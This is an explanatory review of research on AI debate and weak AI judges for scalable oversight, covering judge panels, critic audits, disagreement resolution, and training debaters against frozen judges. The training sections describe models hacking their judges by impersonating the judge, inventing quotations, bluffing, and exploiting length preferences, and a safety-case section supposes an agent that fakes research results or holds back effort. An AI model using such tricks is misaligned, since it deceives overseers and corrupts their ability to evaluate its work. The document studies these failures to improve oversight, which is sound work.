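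When the copies were required to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, and from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges held the true belief. When copies could keep their own opinions, those in the minority gave way to the majority more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%).

Panels of different models did better. With three judges, 18.7% of dissenters who were right gave way, compared with 25.8% of those who were wrong. With seven judges, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports Voudouris and colleagues' case for diverse juries. However, the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. The researchers did not test a simple vote among different models, which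 would be the natural next experiment because voting worked best for people.

### When an AI judge can use a critic

Averages over many models don't show why one judge improves and another gets worse. Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. They compared open consultancy with proposer-critic debate, in which two copies of a strong model debate and a weaker model judges.

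The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. They also read a selection of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
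|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair is partly due to the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points.

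In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

In all five pairs, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that could solve 60% to 74% of the problems scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions. This advantage was not enough, because what matters is whether the critic has information that the judge lacks.

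In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a debate that worked. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. Each point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The program first checked whether such a tree was possible, and it rejected only values of *s* smaller than *n*.

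That check is too weak. The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which one point at the top connects directly to all the others. The top point's subtree has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of size 1, so the total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, the smallest total is 5, but the program would accept a request for a total of 3.

Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out the star and gave a case that would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program. It only had to check one small counterexample that it hadn't thought of, rather than solve the problem.

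In one failed debate, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that looked thorough, but its row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that did not exist in the code. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Older judges made the same kind of mistake. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case. On 12 questions about common misconceptions, half of the errors came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favor. A more careful judge would avoid the logical errors, but removing the ambiguity requires better questions.

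In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. The successful judges were generally more capable models, so debate might simply need a judge above a certain level of capability.

The gains were of a kind useful for training. In the successful pairs, critics reduced the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains, because judges did not improve on the programming tasks when the researchers added a second independent consultant instead of a critic.

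In the successful pairs, the rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. When the researchers removed them and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first message, it gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no clear difference between one round of debate and three. A developer who wants to judge an answer once could therefore skip the rebuttals and save most of the cost. Rebuttals might matter more after training, when a critic may have learned to make false objections that the proposer needs to answer.

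In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion without a judge. A judge is worth keeping because a critic might lie. These critics were free to agree with a solution, and when they were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one. The experiment therefore shows that some weak models can make use of an honest critic, but not how they would handle a dishonest one.

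Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing an AI judge before relying on it. A developer would test whether the critic beats the judge on a small set of tasks with known answers, then read some debates to see whether the judge really checks the objections. This is a practical way to check the judge, but it requires known answers. For research plans or long projects, where nobody can say for certain which work is good, the developer would have to hope that the judge behaves as it did in the audit.

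### Looking for the source of a disagreement

If weak judges struggle to settle a dispute, perhaps the agents should settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's.

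Suppose two models give different figures for the total cost of a loan. They compare their calculations and find that one added interest monthly and the other yearly. The contract specifies monthly interest, so the second model changes its answer. In a debate, it would have had to keep defending the yearly figure.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 expert-level exam questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The models had up to five turns to agree. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then gave the final answer.

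| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each model's case separately | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

The method beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Debate raised the judge's score from 19.6% to 49.2%, but this was no better than chance. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would score 50%. The rise came from narrowing several options down to two, and the arguments added nothing.

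But the judge contributed little to the collaborative method's success. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each set, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was almost exactly that of the answers they agreed on. Before the discussion, the more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average. Always taking that model's first answer would have been slightly more accurate than the judge was after the discussion, but it would have required knowing which model that was.

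Whether discussion helped the judge depended on the models. When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking worked together, the judge was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when it read their cases separately. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was right 56.5% of the time after the discussion and 59.3% with separate cases. GPT-4o changed its position readily in both directions, so the pair's result depended mostly on Claude. With this pair, the collaborative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest of three judges but trailed it by about three points with the two stronger judges.

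Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on a wrong answer. They assume the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and they consider debate equally vulnerable if a model is dishonest. I disagree with the last point. Two dishonest models would only have to agree on a false answer for a judge like these to accept it almost every time. In a debate, each model earns its reward by defeating the other, so at least one of them has a reason to object.

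## What happens when debaters are trained against an AI judge

Training debaters to convince an AI judge also rewards them for finding its weak points, so a judge that grades ordinary answers well may stop being reliable.

### How a good judge goes wrong

Suppose a model answering hard maths questions is right 20% of the time, plainly wrong 75% of the time, and wrong in a fluent, plausible way the other 5%. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the fluent wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct about 90% of the time. The model is then trained in rounds, and each round makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

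| Rounds of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| 26 | 93% | 50% | 47% |
| 60 | 94% | 13% | 16% |

The judge does not change. The first two rounds remove the plainly wrong answers, so accuracy rises sharply. After that, the model can gain only from the small difference between 90% and 95%, so it drifts towards fluent mistakes. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would think the model had improved throughout.

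A judge can accept a fluent answer that contains an ordinary arithmetic mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a small model trained against a larger one. The problem asked how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

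*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems, which it judged without an answer key. Zhou kept the model's written reasoning short so that it would get most of the problems wrong. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

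The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has less room to hack its judge. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was right about 80% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 10 points.

Zhou also found that the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to rework the problem, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. A judge that works independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so it accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets the problems wrong. That limit is 7% for a judge that can solve 93% of the problems, but 80% for one that can solve 20%, which is hardly any protection. Debate is for problems the judge can't solve, so it needs some other defence.

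### One step of debate training

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could provide that defence. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. One step of training goes like this:

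1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice receives *r*, her share of the votes, and Bob receives 1 − *r*, minus a penalty if he exceeds the word limit.
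5. Both rewards update the model, while the judge stays frozen.

A single reward is weak evidence of whether a response was good, because some problems are easy and some solutions are easy to criticize. The researchers therefore sample several responses from the same starting point. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of one solution. Alice's rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, and Bob's are 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0.75. The model learns to write critiques more like the fourth, which earned Bob the most. In the rest of the batch, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and learns in the same way which kind holds up to criticism.

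No true answer enters any of these steps. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

As in the original proposal, only Alice's first response matters after training. In a post explaining the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney, who must argue the case whatever the facts. Bob is allowed to lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's solutions. Researchers should therefore evaluate the method by how often Alice is right rather than how often the judge is.

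### The first gain from training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. An attempt in 2023 had found no such gain. Arnesen's team trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. On each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from each. They then trained it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

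Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants in the same way did not raise it, although they became more convincing. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultants seemed to quote less. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first.

The researchers also showed the arguments to a second judge that wasn't used in training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also tended to do well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned what worked on the first judge in particular. Because the researchers assigned the sides, these results don't show whether training leads a model to choose the right answer.

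### Debate compared with a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, she was rewarded for matching the true answer, which sets a rough upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

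The score was 77.30 with true answers, 74.74 with debate, and 72.63 with the judge alone. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what the developer loses by having no answer key (2.11 of 4.67 points).

That percentage is less certain than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. At the lower end of the researchers' interval for debate (73.69%), it would be 23%. The upper limit also comes from a single training run, compared with three for the judge alone and four for debate. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

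The practical advantage of debate is probably larger than two points, because its accuracy levelled off near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as in the table at the start of this section. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the true answers. A developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training, and so couldn't count on getting 72.63% with the judge alone.

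To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is

(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 0.61.

If the model then learns to get 24 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the coefficient falls to 0.14, although the judge is still correct 69% of the time. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

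In the transcripts, Alice fooled the lone judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's words, writing in an authoritative tone, and declaring problems flawed. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her responses contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other tricks.

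Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. If so, a model that learns to fool the judge on even a few problems might use the same tricks on all of them.

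Debate was slower because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and because only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions.

### What a rebuttal did for a weaker judge

With the standard judge, a rebuttal from Alice after Bob's critique made no difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. Without a critique, Alice fooled the weakened judge faster than she had fooled the standard one. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, Alice ended up almost as accurate as she had been with the standard judge and a critique alone.

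The weak judge was less reliable than the standard one from the start, but with the rebuttal its reliability declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. That would be encouraging for oversight by weak judges, although a less reliable judge slows training.

The arguments were poor. Against the weak judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations against Bob. The judge seemed to examine the mathematics more closely when it had both sides, so the rebuttals may have helped by countering Bob's bluffs, even though Alice's arguments were no more honest.

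### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured longer text, a weakness it shares with many human judges. Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before critiquing it, while she has to write one that will hold up against any critique he makes.

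Alice stops learning if Bob, the critic, wins every vote, because her right and wrong solutions then both get a reward of 0. She still learns to prefer a right solution if it gets two of the eight votes and a wrong one gets none, since their rewards are then 0.25 and 0.

Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 all prevented the collapse. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge the drawback that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The critic can also still be dishonest, because a word limit makes only one kind of dishonesty less effective.

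Bob's instructions made no difference to what he learned. Some versions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. Instead he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, or quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but training still brought her to about the same peak accuracy, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

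They also tried rewarding Bob for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, whether or not Alice was right, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for correctly saying whether she was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. So part of the difficulty is convincing this judge of something true, and a critic will bluff instead if that is easier.

### Why another team's critics hacked the judge

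Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker AI judge. There too, Alice's solutions became more accurate during training. But Bob learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In the version where Bob spoke twice, he first said the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final message, when Alice could no longer reply.

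This fits the arithmetic above. Alice can keep improving even if the judge rejects most of her solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate than correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the task. Before training, the other team's model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). A model with little mathematics left to learn may gain more by learning to persuade. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, and they let the model reason at greater length.

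Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which rewarded Bob only for getting solutions rejected and gave him the last word. But both conditions also held in the main debates in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. The word limit may explain more of it. A 768-token message can run to over 500 words, and Kenton and colleagues' critics also dominated when they could write at length. Nobody has yet tested this by running both set-ups with the same limit, which would be fairly easy.

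### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), which imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then tested the effect of having Alice submit the solution the judge rated highest out of ten, and of having Bob do the same with critiques.

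On programming problems, picking the solution the judge liked best made Alice less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal helped further, but on computer-checked proofs the rebuttal reduced accuracy. Letting Bob pick the most effective of his critiques made almost no difference on any task, so a critic with good instructions seemed to do as well as one trying hard to win.

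Picking the best of ten is much weaker than a full training run, though, so Alice may not have found the tricks that only a trained critic could expose. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests and says it can't rule out a small benefit. Its method also treats each problem separately, so it would miss a trick that a model learns on one problem and uses on the rest. If a fixed critic is enough, training would be much simpler, because the hardest part of Kenton and colleagues' experiment was stopping the trained critic from winning all the time.

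### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Developers would like to predict how soon a judge will fail. One theory is that this depends on how far the model is ahead of its judge, and another is that it depends mainly on how good the judge is. Wang tried to distinguish between these theories by testing two small models with judges of different sizes and families, in 12 pairings, on grade-school maths without debate.

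Wang measured how much each model fooled its judge by taking the wrong answers the judge would have rejected at the start of training and calculating the share it later accepted. One judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and rejected 84%. Later in training it accepted 47%, so the share was (47 − 16) ÷ 84, or about 37%. For other judges it was as high as 99%.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were hacked less deeply (the correlation between this ability and the depth of hacking was −0.69). Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of the depth of hacking. When the same small model was trained against judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers, the depth of hacking reached 37%, 67% and 85%.

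The results on speed count against the first theory. Under that theory, a judge with a larger lead over its model should last at least as long as one with a smaller lead, but in one comparison the model fooled the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap between judge and model. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model being trained, and the exception could solve about as many problems as the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model, the case that matters most for oversight.

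It does suggest choosing a judge by testing it on the model's own answers rather than by its size. Such a test could not replace checks during training. Wang tried to predict the depth of hacking from measurements taken before training, but the results on three new judges were inconclusive.

### Four claims a developer would have to defend

A stable training run on maths problems is far from enough reason to trust a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out what else would be needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and hands over something like a research paper.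 The developer then resets the data centre.

| Claim | Evidence proposed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to its best | A proof that realistic models can play this well, and signs that further training adds little | A way to show that the agent isn't avoiding good strategies on purpose |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the rules of the debate, and trial debates that compare people's verdicts with known answers | Human judgements without large systematic errors, and arguments that survive small errors |
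| Its error rate stays low when it is in use | Continued debate and training on the agent's real work | Confirmation that updates come often enough and reach every copy |
| A low error rate is enough to prevent serious harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that errors can't build up across sessions |

The first claim has the largest gap, since the agent may not have tried every good strategy. Kenton and colleagues partly checked this by matching Alice and Bob each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, and neither cycled through the same strategies. But two agents that were both holding back would produce the same results. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If he can't reduce her reward much, she probably wasn't relying on him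 to hold back. They regard this as one early idea among several and don't know how to get a firm guarantee.

For the second claim, they relied on prover-estimator debate, which had not yet been published, to deal with obfuscated arguments. The theorem now exists, provided that arguments are stable, but when Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, the incentives went wrong even though the rewards carefully matched the theory's assumptions. They used long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The claim also assumes that the judge's errors are mostly random, but Kenton and colleagues' critics found a systematic one, a preference for length, as soon as the rules let them.

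The third claim depends on debates continuing to assess each of the agent's actions after deployment, and on the developer regularly retraining the agent on the results. An agent that behaved well only to get through training would therefore gain little from changing its behavior once it was in use.

The fourth claim depends on whether the agent takes enough wrong actions to carry out sabotage. If it takes 10,000 actions in a session and one in 1,000 is wrong, there are about ten wrong actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as it could. The session is probably safe if sabotage takes at least 50 coordinated actions, but not if it takes five. They add a final check in which several separate debates must all approve the paper. If a false paper passes one debate 20% of the time and the debates err independently, it passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. Extra debates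 don't help if the paper contains a flaw that fools the judge every time.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Even a complete version would cover only settings where a few mistakes do little damage. Kenton and colleagues' results support part of the second claim. Their judge stayed fairly reliable during training, but they tested it only on problems with definite answers, and they could measure its faults.

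### Whether winning teaches the right answers

Most debate theory concerns agents that already know what will convince the judge. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, and count how often one debater, Alice, proposes a wrong answer while learning.

In one example, the debaters argue the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments for it. One argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever Bob says, but after the other, the judge adopts whatever answer Bob gives. Neither debater knows which argument is which.

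Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which has a one in four chance of happening. If Bob disagrees with her, she loses and tries something else. If he agrees, the judge approves, and she repeats the wrong answer forever. Over 1,000 rounds, Alice makes an average of at least 250 mistakes when Bob agrees, because she is wrong in every round of a quarter of all runs. When Bob always disagrees, the average is at most 1.5.

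In earlier theory, each debater aimed to minimise its losses in the worst case. In that case Alice always has the decisive argument and Bob loses every round whatever he does, so agreeing is as good for him as disagreeing. Lechner and colleagues propose to compare Bob's losses only with those he could have avoided, a quantity known as regret. Disagreeing is then clearly better, and they prove that the number of wrong answers can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The rewards *r* and 1 − *r* already favour disagreeing, so this failure seems unlikely in Kenton and colleagues' set-up unless Bob never tries it, a possibility that again falls under the first claim of the safety case.

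Regret doesn't solve every problem. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one, yet can't tell which argument will win. In the worst case, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, because Alice can give the right answer and still lose, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training for this reason. But the example assumes that the cooperating debaters are trying to be right, and a developer who could assume that would need debate much less.

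A few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause debaters to make many more mistakes during training. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the debaters would make *d* mistakes before learning the right answers. If the judge then gives *k* wrong verdicts, there are cases where the number of mistakes is at least proportional to *k* times *d*. With *d* at 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes. A model that learns from labelled examples is much less affected, since over a long run its error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. Debaters see only whether an argument succeeded, never the right answer, so one wrong verdict can mislead them about many questions. The result was proved for debaters that cooperate, and it requires only occasional errors by the judge, not the systematic ones that a trained critic searches for.
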